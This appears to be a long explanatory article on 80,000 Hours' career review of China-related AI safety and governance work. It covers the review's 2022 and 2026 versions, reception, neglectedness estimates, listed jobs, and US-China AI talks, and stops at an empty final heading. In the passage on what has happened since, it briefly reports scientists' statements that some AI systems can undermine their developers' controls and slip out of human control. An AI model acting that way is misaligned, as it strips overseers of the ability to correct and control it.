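# The 80,000 Hours career review of China-related AI safety and governance work (2022)

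## What is the review, where did it come from and how was it received?

80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths* is an online career guide for people who want to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, either by working in China or by improving understanding between China and the West. 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that researches which careers do the most good and advises people on them, published the guide in February 2022, made only small edits over the next four years, and rewrote much of it in 2026. The revision keeps the original structure but changes the evidence, the employers and some of the warnings, so a description of one version may not fit the other.

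AI safety here means technical work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. 80,000 Hours uses "China–Western coordination" to mean mutual understanding and joint action between Chinese and Western actors.

The organisation developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and it is still one of the main ways people join that movement. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported 6.6 million visits to its website in 2024 and about 1,400 advising calls a year. It also reported that 59% of respondents to a 2024 survey of the movement said the organisation was important in getting them involved. In early 2025 the organisation narrowed its main effort to one problem, the arrival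 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

Career reviews are 80,000 Hours' articles on particular lines of work. There are more than twenty, and 80,000 Hours ranks the careers roughly by expected impact. Because a ranking can't determine which career is best for an individual, it also asks readers to consider personal fit (how well they are likely to do in a particular job) and career capital (the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that open later options). When choosing problems, it also considers neglectedness (how few people work on a problem) and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring).

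### The 2018 guide

Four years before the 2022 review, Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse (2018) announced in *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* that 80,000 Hours would add "China specialists" to its list of priority paths. These were the roles it most wanted people to fill within the problems it cared about most. Besides AI, the article discussed biosecurity, nuclear security and factory farming.

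According to Todd and Tse, Western organisations in effective altruism struggled to find anyone who combined deep knowledge of the movement with knowledge of China, or who had contacts among the relevant Chinese experts. They thought the path would suit someone with an interest in China whose strengths were in the humanities, and that people with strong quantitative skills would probably do better to go straight into AI or biorisk research.

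*Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, as the 80,000 Hours guide is now called, gives a rough guess that the movement needs at least 10 such people within a few years, each with three or more years spent studying the relevant topics or living in China. Its breakdown is four people on AI, two on biological risks, two on foreign relations and one on something else, which adds up to nine rather than 10. Reaching the target would take a wider pool, so it seemed reasonable for 30 or more people to try the path seriously and for a network of over 100 to form within two years. These figures appear in a version that the 80,000 Hours archive dates to December 2023. 80,000 Hours based the surrounding careers advice on several weeks of work by one commissioned expert, and called that work very preliminary.

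Todd and Tse did not want anyone to go to China and recruit. Their main worry was lock-in, the tendency of a first message to persist. Years after its early publicity in the UK and US, many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), despite its repeated corrections. A bad start could do more harm in China, a one-party state that practises censorship and is often wary of non-governmental groups that try to bring about change from below. An organisation blacklisted by the authorities is unlikely to get a second chance.

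The first Chinese translation of "effective altruism", 有效利他主义, used a word for altruism that implies great self-sacrifice. It also sounded foreign and like a political ideology. One proposed translation of "existential risk" differed by a single character from the name of a computer game. Much of the English material was about giving to charities in Africa, which made little sense in a country that forbids foreign non-profits from raising funds. Todd and Tse preferred a few strong connections with Chinese experts because they lacked knowledge, which neither money nor a large membership would provide.

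In March 2018, Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* extended the argument beyond China. It recommends talking to individuals first, then building a community of about 100, writing new materials for the local culture, testing them on that community, and only then publishing. David Moss replied that most of this counted against mass publicity much more than against translation, since small groups need something to read in their own language. A Chinese national living in the West broadly agreed with Todd but had heard from missionary friends that the Chinese police also watched, and sometimes harassed, small gatherings. This evidence was second-hand and about ten years old, but it weakens the assumption that personal contact is the safe option. Todd later became more favourable to expanding into new languages and cited the Tianxia Fellowship in China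 as an example of how to do it.

### The 2022 text and its two labels

80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths* (2022) deals only with AI, leaving out pandemics, nuclear weapons and farm animals. The date usually given for it, 9 February 2022, comes from an audio edition, and some of the research is a few months older, including a staff count from October 2021. Its tagline was "Do you have a background in China?", but the intended readership was somewhat wider. Some of the nine kinds of job it covers are mainly for Chinese citizens, while others are open to both Chinese and Western readers. It refers Westerners who have yet to learn about China to the 2018 guide.

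The summary has two labels, one for the career and one for the research behind the page. The career is labelled "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent", which 80,000 Hours explains as meaning that it will be the highest-impact option for some people, if their fit is especially good. Someone with fluent Mandarin, a research record and the right citizenship might therefore take this as strong encouragement, but most other people should not. The research is labelled "Based on a shallow investigation". Shallow reviews are generally worse than medium-depth ones at working out what an employer will ask for and how readers can test their fit, which matters here because the recommendation depends on fit.

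The 2018 guide now has the better rating on both scales, with "Recommended" and "medium-depth investigation". Its careers research was preliminary, so the difference in depth may not mean much. The recommendation label is also not entirely consistent with the rest of the site. In 2025, 80,000 Hours' archive page *Top-recommended careers* included China-related AI safety and governance, although the site had another archive called *Sometimes-recommended careers*. These ratings are judgement calls. In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a forum thread about the rankings in general, website director Arden Koehler explained that staff gather views from inside and outside the organisation before making them.

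No launch-day copy of the page is available, so one or both labels may have been added later. The copy that has them also links to an interview with the researcher Sihao Huang, which the 80,000 Hours podcast released in July 2024, so somebody edited the page at least two years after launch. The labels can therefore be safely quoted as part of the edited version, but not as part of the original.

### What changed in 2026

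80,000 Hours updated the review in February 2026, almost exactly four years after publication, according to its archive. The revised page has a slightly shorter title, *China-related AI safety and governance*, and the same two labels.

When 80,000 Hours revised the review in 2026, it made the most thorough changes to the evidence that people in China care about AI safety. The 2022 evidence included an early 2020 survey of 49 Chinese researchers, some published sets of principles and a 2021 article by Chinese scientists. 80,000 Hours replaced these with more recent events, such as China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, and a 2025 governance framework that lists loss of human control as a danger. New lists of employers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which did not exist when the 2022 text came out.

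The 2022 text sorted its jobs into three groups by how much citizenship was likely to matter. The 2026 revision has one list, preceded by a new section titled "Do I need to be Chinese to pursue these paths?" The section answers that formal requirements are rare outside jobs with a security clearance (official permission to handle secret government information), but that citizenship matters a good deal in work close to the Chinese government.

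80,000 Hours presented safety research at Chinese AI companies in 2022 mainly as a way to encourage safer development and eventually reach a senior position. By 2026 it warned that such a job carries "a substantial risk of harm", because the employee might speed up the technology and worsen a race between companies or countries. It also noted that Huawei, SenseTime and Z.ai are under US trade restrictions, and that working at one of them could make it harder to get an American security clearance later.

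The revision kept much of the review, including the headings of the five arguments for the work and the four against it, and the estimate that the median person on this path will have little impact. It also kept the 2021 estimate that around 100 people in the world work full time on China–Western coordination on AI. That estimate is based on an October 2021 count, in which three of 60 staff at two organisations were working on China-related topics. This is a weakness in the revision, because 80,000 Hours updated the evidence of Chinese interest but left the evidence of neglectedness more than four years old, in a field that it describes on the same page as quickly evolving.

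### Reception

Few published reactions to the 2022 review exist, and fewer still criticise it directly. Most of its documented circulation came from 80,000 Hours itself. On 23 February 2023, the organisation's second podcast, 80k After Hours, released *China-related AI safety and governance paths* (2023), a 48-minute reading of the review by Perrin Walker. In September 2023, 80,000 Hours reissued the reading as a bonus episode in its collection *The 80000 Hours Podcast on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

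The clearest sign of outside use is that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk, included the 2022 text in the careers week of its AI governance course. The course's audio feed also has a reading of the 80,000 Hours page. The course organisers evidently thought the text worth most of an hour of a student's time, but its inclusion isn't evidence that any student went on to take one of the jobs.

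None of the more than one hundred posts on the Effective Altruism Forum's *China* topic page is about the 2022 review. The forum is the movement's main discussion site, so one would expect any argument about the review to appear there. Someone has to add the topic label to each post, so the page could be missing a small discussion, but probably not a lively one. The 2018 guide also drew little response on the forum. Todd's announcement of the new priority path received 15 points and no comments, while his post a few days later on translation and spreading effective altruism abroad received 66 points and 51 comments.

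At least one reader is known to have tried to act on the 2018 guide. In *How to improve China-Western coordination on EA issues*, Kehoe (2021) described six years at start-ups with operations in both the US and China, mentioned finding the guide, and asked what projects existed on climate or AI. The one substantive reply was an invitation to a Slack group. This is a single case, and its outcome is unknown. But Kehoe had much the background that Todd and Tse had been looking for, and nearly four years after the guide appeared there was no obvious job to suggest.

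The sharpest complaint is about the caution over outreach. In February 2023 a commenter in the forum thread *Question about contacting EAs in China* blamed Todd's caution for delaying most efforts to translate the movement's materials into Chinese "for many years", and called Todd "without doubt the most influential China expert in our community", which may well be ironic. This is one person's view, given without examples. It is aimed at the translation post, but it would also apply to the guide, which makes much the same case.

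Some translation did go ahead. In August 2022 a forum user, gpcn, wrote that more people were pursuing careers at the intersection of China and global priorities than at the time of the 2018 guide, and that this growth had helped to bring out Chinese editions of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on controlling AI, and *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. gpcn still advised against broad outreach, but invited readers to help with further translations and programmes that others were planning "in a thoughtful and culturally appropriate way". Neither book is an introduction to effective altruism, so the two editions do not really address the commenter's point. They do suggest that by 2022 people in this circle had stopped waiting and begun translating selectively, and the 2022 text includes translators among its recommended careers.

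80,000 Hours' own accounts of its impact are little help in judging the page, because they give results for whole programmes that nobody could trace to one career review. In 2025 the organisation knew of 142 people who had found positions through its job board during 2024, and of 24 placements since 2023 in which its lists of candidates for employers had made some difference. At the time, its marketing staff were planning to reach more Chinese students in English-speaking countries, a group close to the readers the 2022 tagline addressed.

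## Is the argument for this work sound?

In both the 2022 text and the 2026 revision, 80,000 Hours starts from the size of the risk and concludes that one more person working on it would be useful. It argues that advanced AI could do catastrophic damage, and that preventing this may take more international cooperation than the world has ever achieved. China and the US are unlikely to cooperate without deliberate effort, people in China are becoming more interested in the subject, and hardly anyone works on bringing the two sides together. If the work fails, knowledge of China is still useful elsewhere. Some of these steps are much better supported than others.

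### Public goods, races and rivals

A public good is something people benefit from whether or not they have paid for it, like clean air, and markets usually supply too little of it. 80,000 Hours regards a lower risk of AI catastrophe as a global public good. Everybody gains from it, but the country or company that takes the precautions bears the whole burden, such as slower progress. Suppose a precaution costs China $10 billion and is worth $30 billion to the world, with everyone benefiting equally. China has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so it gets back less than $6 billion and has no selfish reason to act, even though the world as a whole would come out $20 billion ahead.

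If the precaution were worth 60 units, however, China's share would be about 12, and China should go ahead without waiting for other countries. A great danger gives a large country reason to act alone, if its leaders believe the danger is real. Cooperation matters most when leaders doubt the danger, or when one country's precautions are useless because its rivals don't take them.

80,000 Hours fears that a race to be first with a valuable technology will lead governments and companies to cut corners on safety. It cites an American national security commission, which expected whoever put AI to use first to have an advantage, and China's 2017 AI plan, which called on the country to seize the "strategic initiative". The footnotes contain two good objections. Companies that come second can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before they commit. And in pharmaceuticals, where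 being first is also an advantage, market forces, regulation and legal liability can keep companies from abandoning safety. Those restraints work mostly within a country, though, so the comparison is less reassuring for firms in rival countries than for firms in the same one.

80,000 Hours bases its claim that China and the US won't cooperate of their own accord partly on power transition theory, the theory that conflict becomes more likely when a rising power that dislikes the existing order catches up with the dominant one. It admits that scholars dispute both the theory and its application to China. It also cites the two governments' different ideas about values and the proper uses of technology as an obstacle to cooperation. Even if all this is right, it shows only that the problem is hard. An extra analyst or translator helps only if someone is willing to listen and there aren't already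 enough people doing the work.

It is sensible to count the fallback careers in favor of this work, since China matters to most of the problems 80,000 Hours cares about and Western demand for people who understand it is growing. These careers are less dependable for anyone who wants to work in a Western government, because time spent in China can count against an applicant.

### How many people already do this work?

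80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full time on AI governance, and that less than 10% of them are trying to improve China–Western coordination, which makes fewer than 100 people. The next paragraph gives the figure as "only around 100", which turns an upper limit into an estimate.

The 10% is based on an October 2021 count of three staff in 60 at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Partnership on AI. That is 5%, and 5% of 1,000 is 50. Since 1,000 is an upper limit, the count implies 50 people or fewer, at most half the number in the text.

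Three people are very few to extrapolate from. Even if the 60 were a random sample of the field, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, or 10 to 140 people in 1,000. But the sample wasn't random, and both organisations are Western, so we can infer little from it about people doing similar work in Beijing or Shanghai. The count also included affiliates and research fellows, who may not have been full time, and work on a "China-related" topic may not involve coordination. The conclusion is about "AI safety and governance", but the calculation leaves out technical safety researchers, of whom 80,000 Hours thinks there are a few hundred.

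80,000 Hours reused the calculation in its 2026 revision, and there seems to be no newer published count. But the revision lists eight Chinese think tanks and university centres that do AI-related work and says they have "thousands of members". Most presumably work on other things, but if there were 5,000 members and one in fifty worked on coordination with the West, those 100 people alone would double the estimate.

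Whether the field has 50 people or 200, it is small for a relationship between the world's two largest economies, so it is probably still neglected. The difference matters more to someone deciding whether to join. A common rule of thumb for research is that each doubling of the workforce adds roughly the same amount of progress, which makes the value of one more person inversely proportional to the number already working. The 51st person would then add about four times as much as the 201st.

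### Why would the typical person achieve little?

Both versions warn that the median person on this path, the one in the middle if we lined everyone up by impact, will probably have little. 80,000 Hours gives four conditions for a large impact:

- The person is in a position to influence important decisions about AI at the time when someone has to make them.
- The person has the judgement and expertise to push those decisions in a good direction.
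- Advanced AI turns out to have major potential benefits or dangers.
- The coordination problem is solvable, but would not get solved anyway.

In discussing judgement, 80,000 Hours draws a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which it says a clever and motivated person would have struggled to make go better or worse in the long run.

The review gives no probabilities, so these numbers are only an illustration. If the four conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%, or one in sixteen. For the typical person to have a large impact, that combined chance would have to exceed 50%, which would require about 84% for each condition.

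The conditions are probably not independent. Someone with good judgement is more likely to get an influential job, so the first two conditions tend to occur together. Great benefits from AI could make cooperation more important but also, as 80,000 Hours notes, make it harder to persuade anyone to give up a lead. Obvious dangers could instead frighten governments into an agreement without outside help. If four conditions each have a 50% chance, the chance that all four hold could in principle be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on how they are related.

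The conditions about AI and coordination are also the same for everyone. If no agreement between the two countries is possible, everyone working towards one will fail, however able they are. Having more people on this path makes it more likely that one of them will be in the right place, but it does not reduce this shared risk.

80,000 Hours still recommends the path, because a few very large successes can make the average result good even when the typical result is poor. This is a legitimate argument, but it needs more than a small probability and a large prize. It can be written as a comparison:

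pG + (1 − p)B − H > A

Here p is the chance that all four conditions hold, and G is the good the person then does beyond what a replacement would have done. B is the value of the person's work in all other cases, including any fallback career. H is the expected harm, and A is the expected value of the best alternative career. If p is one in sixteen and B and H are both zero, G must be more than sixteen times A for this path to be the better choice. 80,000 Hours says impact could be "very large indeed" if the conditions hold, but doesn't estimate any of these quantities. If the person also had a one in sixteen chance of doing equally great harm, the expected gain and harm would cancel out, leaving only B. So the argument depends heavily on G and H, which we know least about, and on the person, whose abilities affect nearly every term. That is a good reason to recommend the path only to people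 who are an especially good fit.

### Was there any interest in China to build on?

The only figures on Chinese opinion in the 2022 review come from an early 2020 survey of 49 Chinese AI researchers by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. According to 80,000 Hours, 71% (35 people) thought that the general level of concern about AI safety in China was moderate and 6% (three) thought it was significant, while 96% (47) saw a need for international conventions and safeguards for a "next generation" of AI.

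This is thin evidence. The researchers were judging the mood of the country rather than reporting their own concern. CSET published the results in a report on brain-inspired AI and brain–computer interfaces, so the respondents may not have been typical of the field. Supporting conventions in a survey doesn't commit a scientist to anything, and none of the 49 had yet seen ChatGPT. Chinese also has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so someone who is concerned about *anquan* may be thinking of hackers or social unrest. 80,000 Hours concluded only that the problem was "somewhat tractable" compared with a world in which nobody in China cared, and said it was highly uncertain beyond that.

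Lao Mein (2023), a Chinese user of the forum LessWrong, was much more pessimistic in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*. Some Western readers had taken China's draft rules for generative AI as a sign that Beijing might agree to an AI treaty. Lao Mein called the draft a public relations statement that nobody in China was discussing. Even if it became law, Lao Mein argued, regulating AI at home would no more show interest in a treaty than regulating nuclear power stations shows interest in nuclear disarmament. Lao Mein added that Chinese scientists had learned which phrases Western journals like, and that China wanted to win the AI race and would count a tie as a loss.

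The post was equally critical of the people trying to start an AI safety field in China. Lao Mein wrote that effective altruists had been trying for more than five years, "and I see no field". Lao Mein found Chinese forums on the subject full of expatriates writing in English. The one significant group was Concordia AI, in Beijing, and the one team doing technical work was funded by its founder. Lao Mein blamed a shortage of people who could deal with both Western effective altruists and Chinese engineers. Lao Mein thought that hiring ten graduates in Shanghai to do technical research would achieve more than ten expatriates "field-building" in Beijing.

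Several commenters found fault with the evidence. One complained that the post linked to no sources for its factual claims, and thought regulating nuclear power *was* some signal about disarmament. Another, who had left China in 2015, said their interview about AI safety with a Chinese magazine got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only favourable comments. A third, with business experience in China, thought the many engineers among China's senior leaders would take a technical argument about risk seriously.

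In the most interesting reply, a commenter accepted much of the post but argued that China's leaders could want limits on AI without fearing extinction, if they see it as a threat to stability at home, and that American models could threaten that stability as much as Chinese ones. Lao Mein doubted that chatbots could destabilise a country where people have to register with their real identity to post online. Someone then asked why, if chatbots posed no such threat, the regulator had proposed rules that would make large models harder to train, and got no direct answer.

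Lao Mein's diagnosis supports 80,000 Hours' argument more than its gloomy tone suggests. If the bottleneck is a shortage of people who understand both sides, training such people is the right response, and one commenter posted a link to the 2022 text. The criticism is stronger evidence against the idea that effective altruism is a good way to introduce AI safety to China. Lao Mein's colleagues listened with interest to the arguments about risk and said they might change jobs for good pay, but they found altruism itself embarrassing.

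### What has happened since?

Within weeks of the post, leading Chinese academics signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace the China AI Safety and Development Association back to such statements and to China's presence at the British AI safety summit of November 2023. The association launched publicly in Paris in February 2025, though 80,000 Hours dates it to 2024 in the 2026 revision. A similar name had appeared on a slide at the United Nations in September 2024.

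The association is a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it doesn't appear to test AI models itself, though some of its members do. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind it are sincerely worried, but that the government's support probably has more to do with having a say in global discussions. Contrary to Lao Mein's account, ideas from abroad did catch on, and Concordia AI, which Lao Mein had credited only with field-building, had a member on the writing team of an international scientific report on AI safety. But this doesn't justify great hope for readers of a careers website, few of whom will ever be as well placed as the people who built the association, who included a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

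Lao Mein was closer to the truth about regulation. 80,000 Hours cites the compulsory security assessments in China's 2023 rules for generative AI as a sign of growing attention to safety. Singer and colleagues say the assessments are mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive content, and that the final rules were milder than the draft because the government wanted economic growth.

The other evidence in the 2026 revision is more relevant. China's 2025 governance framework (version 2.0) recognises both loss of human control and the risk that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. At a dialogue in Shanghai the same year, leading Chinese and foreign scientists agreed on a statement that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' controls. People who attend such meetings tend to be worried already, so the statement is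 weak evidence of what Chinese scientists in general think, but it is far more specific than anything in the 2020 survey.

In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay that reported early signs of frontier models slipping out of human control and raised the possibility of a threat to humanity's survival. Qiushi is written for the party itself, so it is hard to explain the essay as public relations aimed at foreigners. Lao Mein might still not be convinced, since he dismissed party slogans as play-acting.

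### Are the two governments talking?

China and the United States are reaching agreements on AI, though mostly about how to talk. The first official AI dialogue under their trade consultations took place in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House and Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from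 escalating, though the summit brought no major breakthrough.

China still prefers the United Nations as the main forum. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated this preference three days after the visit, while also welcoming further talks with Washington.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he announced the agreement after the summit, and adds that the US had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips just that Monday. The agreement requires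 keeping humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but by late November neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal are now straining the wider truce. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December.

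All this makes coordination look more tractable than it did in 2022, but its effect on the case for joining the field is less clear. Governments that are already negotiating may need outsiders less, and the fourth condition requires that the problem wouldn't get solved anyway. But someone still has to define an incident and work out which tests the two sides can safely share, and that requires people who understand both the technology and the other country.

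### How could the work do harm?

80,000 Hours warns in both versions that well-meaning people could make matters worse, particularly by acting alone. The risk depends on how many people could act as well as on how reckless they are. If each of 100 people can take some risky step without anyone else's consent, such as a public appeal to Chinese officials, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 87%. With ten people it is 18%. A growing field therefore becomes more likely to cause accidents unless its members consult one another, and 80,000 Hours advises them to avoid acting unilaterally even when they feel sure. But a cautious network can also hold up good projects, which was the complaint about translation into Chinese.

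Openness about AI research may help people misuse it, or help whoever is behind catch up, making the race closer. That complicates the case for a career that consists largely of passing information between rivals. For example, China and the US have an obvious reason to share tests of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous chemical, but the questions and the model's best answers may themselves be dangerous.

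80,000 Hours also worries that a useful compromise could enable abuses of AI. It gives no example, but Chinese safety testing is one. Singer and colleagues found that members of the new association test models for catastrophic risks and also for output that the government considers harmful to China's image. A foreign researcher who helps improve these tests may make AI safer but also make censorship more efficient.

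For cases like this, 80,000 Hours suggests weighing the expected benefits against the harms, considering one's reputation, and asking whether the same or worse would happen without one's involvement. The last question needs care, because if someone else would have done the harm anyway, someone else might well have done the good too, which would leave less reason to take the job.

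## Which jobs does it recommend, and who can get them?

The 2022 text and the 2026 revision list the same nine jobs in the same order. Four are in China, three are in Britain or the United States, and the other two, cooperation research and translation, are possible almost anywhere.

| Job | Work | Route to influence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at a Chinese company | Technical safety research on the company's models | Safer products and, with seniority, industry standards | Could speed up AI; needs leaders who already care |
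| Safety researcher at a Chinese university lab | Similar research, plus teaching | Students, colleagues and sometimes policy drafting | US restrictions on several institutions |
| Governance researcher at a Chinese think tank | Policy advice and public research | Direct links to ministries | Often needs Chinese citizenship in practice |
| Researcher at a long-term-focused group | Study of AI in China and of ways to avoid a race | Advice under less pressure to seek national advantage | Few China posts |
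| Researcher on cooperation problems | Study of how machines and people can cooperate | Ideas for agreements between countries | A long way from theory to diplomacy |
| Translator or publishing adviser | Translation of AI documents and books | A shared understanding of the risks | Few full-time jobs |
| Policy adviser at a Chinese company | Risk assessment, compliance and contact with regulators | Practices that other companies may copy | Conflict with profit |
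| Policy adviser at a US or UK company | Advice on China and joint research with Chinese labs | Western labs' influence on labs elsewhere | Few advertised posts; wary employers |
| China AI analyst at a Western think tank | Reports and briefings | Officials, the press and unofficial talks | More applicants than jobs |

### The jobs in China

Safety researchers at companies and universities would work on much the same problems. These include alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intended), robustness (keeping it reliable when the input is unusual or hostile) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside it). A company researcher is closer to the systems people use, while a professor can train students and, if senior enough, may help draft policy. Companies and universities also work together. Researchers at Peking University, for example, have worked with Alibaba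 on alignment.

In 2022, 80,000 Hours warned that a young researcher who wouldn't leave China might struggle to find a supervisor. It listed two groups at Tsinghua University, Quanshi Zhang's interpretability lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a government-backed research institute. In the 2026 revision, 80,000 Hours dropped the warning and listed six places, including labs at Peking University, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also advised senior researchers to consider any well-resourced lab where they could start their own safety project.

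Governance researchers at Chinese think tanks probably have the most direct access to policymakers of anyone in the table, because the government backs nearly all of these institutions. Most members of one centre at Tsinghua are retired officials. But advisers don't control what a government does with their advice, and 80,000 Hours said in 2022 that this job might call for especially strong ethical judgement.

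Policy advisers at Chinese companies might work in a research institute like Tencent's or Alibaba's, or in compliance. DeepSeek has advertised such work under the title "AGI Legal Counsel". Outsiders can't easily tell which of these teams have management's support, and 80,000 Hours says companies sometimes take safety seriously only after a high-profile incident. An adviser may therefore need to spend years building contacts and waiting for the right moment. In 2026, 80,000 Hours added that some of these jobs may look good for the world while mostly helping the company succeed.

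### The jobs elsewhere

The groups focused on the long term are GovAI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In both versions, 80,000 Hours is unsure how many full-time China specialists these groups can employ, and suggests volunteering or contract work instead. Volunteers and contractors would have to propose and run projects with little direction.

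Cooperation research has the least obvious connection with China. Researchers draw on game theory and the study of how artificial agents interact to work out how to build agents that can cooperate with one another and with people. 80,000 Hours thinks the results could help countries coordinate, though lessons about artificial agents may not carry over to governments, which have armies and keep secrets. It hasn't explored the Chinese research in depth.

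The case for translators starts from an imbalance noted by Jeff Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter. Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western coverage of AI, but Western readers don't get Chinese coverage translated as quickly. Machine translation has reduced the need for people to do basic translation. Jordan Schneider, founder of the China newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, argues in its revised career guide, *Policy*, that fluency is still valuable because it helps an analyst know where to look and what to believe. This suggests that careers in choosing and explaining documents will last longer than careers in translating them.

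American and British AI companies rarely advertise policy jobs about China, so 80,000 Hours suggests creating one from within, for example by advising colleagues on how an announcement will look to Chinese readers. Its examples of leading Western labs are out of date. Even in the 2026 revision, they include Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023, and leave out Anthropic.

Analysts at Western think tanks can reach officials directly and the public through the press. Some also take part in track-two dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. Both versions of the review list GovAI, the Brookings Institution, the Center for a New American Security and CSET, and the revision adds the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

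### Do you need to be Chinese?

In 2022, 80,000 Hours sorted the jobs into three groups:

- Safety research at Chinese companies and universities, and governance research at Chinese think tanks, were probably most suitable for people "of Chinese citizenship and/or heritage".
- Citizenship was less likely to matter for long-term-focused research, cooperation research and translation.
- Its relevance was unclear for policy advisers at companies in either country and for analysts at Western think tanks.

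The first group combined two different obstacles. For the technical jobs, the obstacle was mainly language and culture, which a foreigner can learn and a person of Chinese descent may not know. Deep Speech 2, a paper on a speech recognition system from Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory, had many co-authors who were not Chinese. For the think tanks, the obstacle was citizenship, which learning the language and culture would not change.

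The 2026 revision separates language from citizenship more clearly. 80,000 Hours says jobs in China are hard to do well without strong Chinese, whatever the applicant's nationality, and that citizenship matters most in work close to the government. For coordination work, a mix of nationalities is often an advantage. The revision departs most from the 2022 grouping on technical jobs, since China has recently tried to attract more foreigners to them.

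One such effort is the K visa, which China launched in October 2025 to let foreign scientists and engineers work there more flexibly and for longer. In 2022, 80,000 Hours said foreigners generally needed two years of relevant experience to get a work visa, or one year with certain master's degrees. The revision drops this advice without explaining how far the K visa changes those requirements, so a recent graduate would need to check the current rules.

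Even with a visa, foreigners are unlikely to get Chinese government jobs, although no public rule formally bars them. 80,000 Hours warns that China's State Secrets Law exposes foreigners who handle sensitive government information to serious legal risk. A foreign governance researcher may therefore be able to join a Chinese university but never see the government documents that matter to their work.

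### Could joining a Chinese company make things worse?

80,000 Hours named Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and RealAI in 2022, noting that all four had worked on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model. By 2026 it had added DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI, SenseTime and Z.ai. It said that most of the nine had done some safety-relevant work, and its general example was still testing against adversarial attacks. Such testing is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, because companies also have a commercial reason to do it. Customers don't want a face recognition system that a pair of printed glasses can fool. We can't infer from this testing whether a company would hold back a powerful model that it couldn't control.

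The newer warning, that an employee may simply accelerate AI, applies to safety researchers too. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so the company can earn more and spend more on the next model. Suppose a researcher lowers the chance that their own company causes a disaster from 1% to 0.9%. If the company's faster progress leads two rivals to cut testing, raising each rival's risk from 1% to 1.1%, the three risks add up to 3.1% instead of 3%. These numbers are invented to show how good safety work could still leave the world slightly worse off. One employee will rarely have much effect on a race.

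In 2026, 80,000 Hours recommended the job only under leaders who already care about safety, because attitudes are hard to change from within. This is sensible but leaves fewer openings. Leaders who care have probably begun to hire safety researchers already, so the best employer would be one that is willing to hire them but still short of people. To find one, 80,000 Hours suggests checking whether a company has kept its public promises and talking to people who work there.

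Working for some Chinese organisations could also limit an employee's later career. The United States restricts trade with Huawei, SenseTime, Z.ai and BAAI, mainly through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports are restricted. The list is aimed at organisations, but 80,000 Hours warns that having worked for one of them could make it harder to join sensitive projects with American partners. It also describes BAAI as particularly active in promoting international cooperation on safety, although the Commerce Department claims that BAAI sought advanced technology for military purposes.

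Universities are no longer a safe alternative. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to its list of problematic foreign institutions, according to *China fordert Ende der US-Sanktionen gegen chinesische Forschungseinrichtungen* (任, 2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet China.org.cn. The list now has 130 institutions, 88 of them in China. The two newly listed universities host two of the six academic options in the 2026 revision and one of its eight governance centres. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in the article expects the listing to make lasting partnerships with American institutions harder, which would weaken one of the main reasons for working at these universities.

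### The September 2026 advisory

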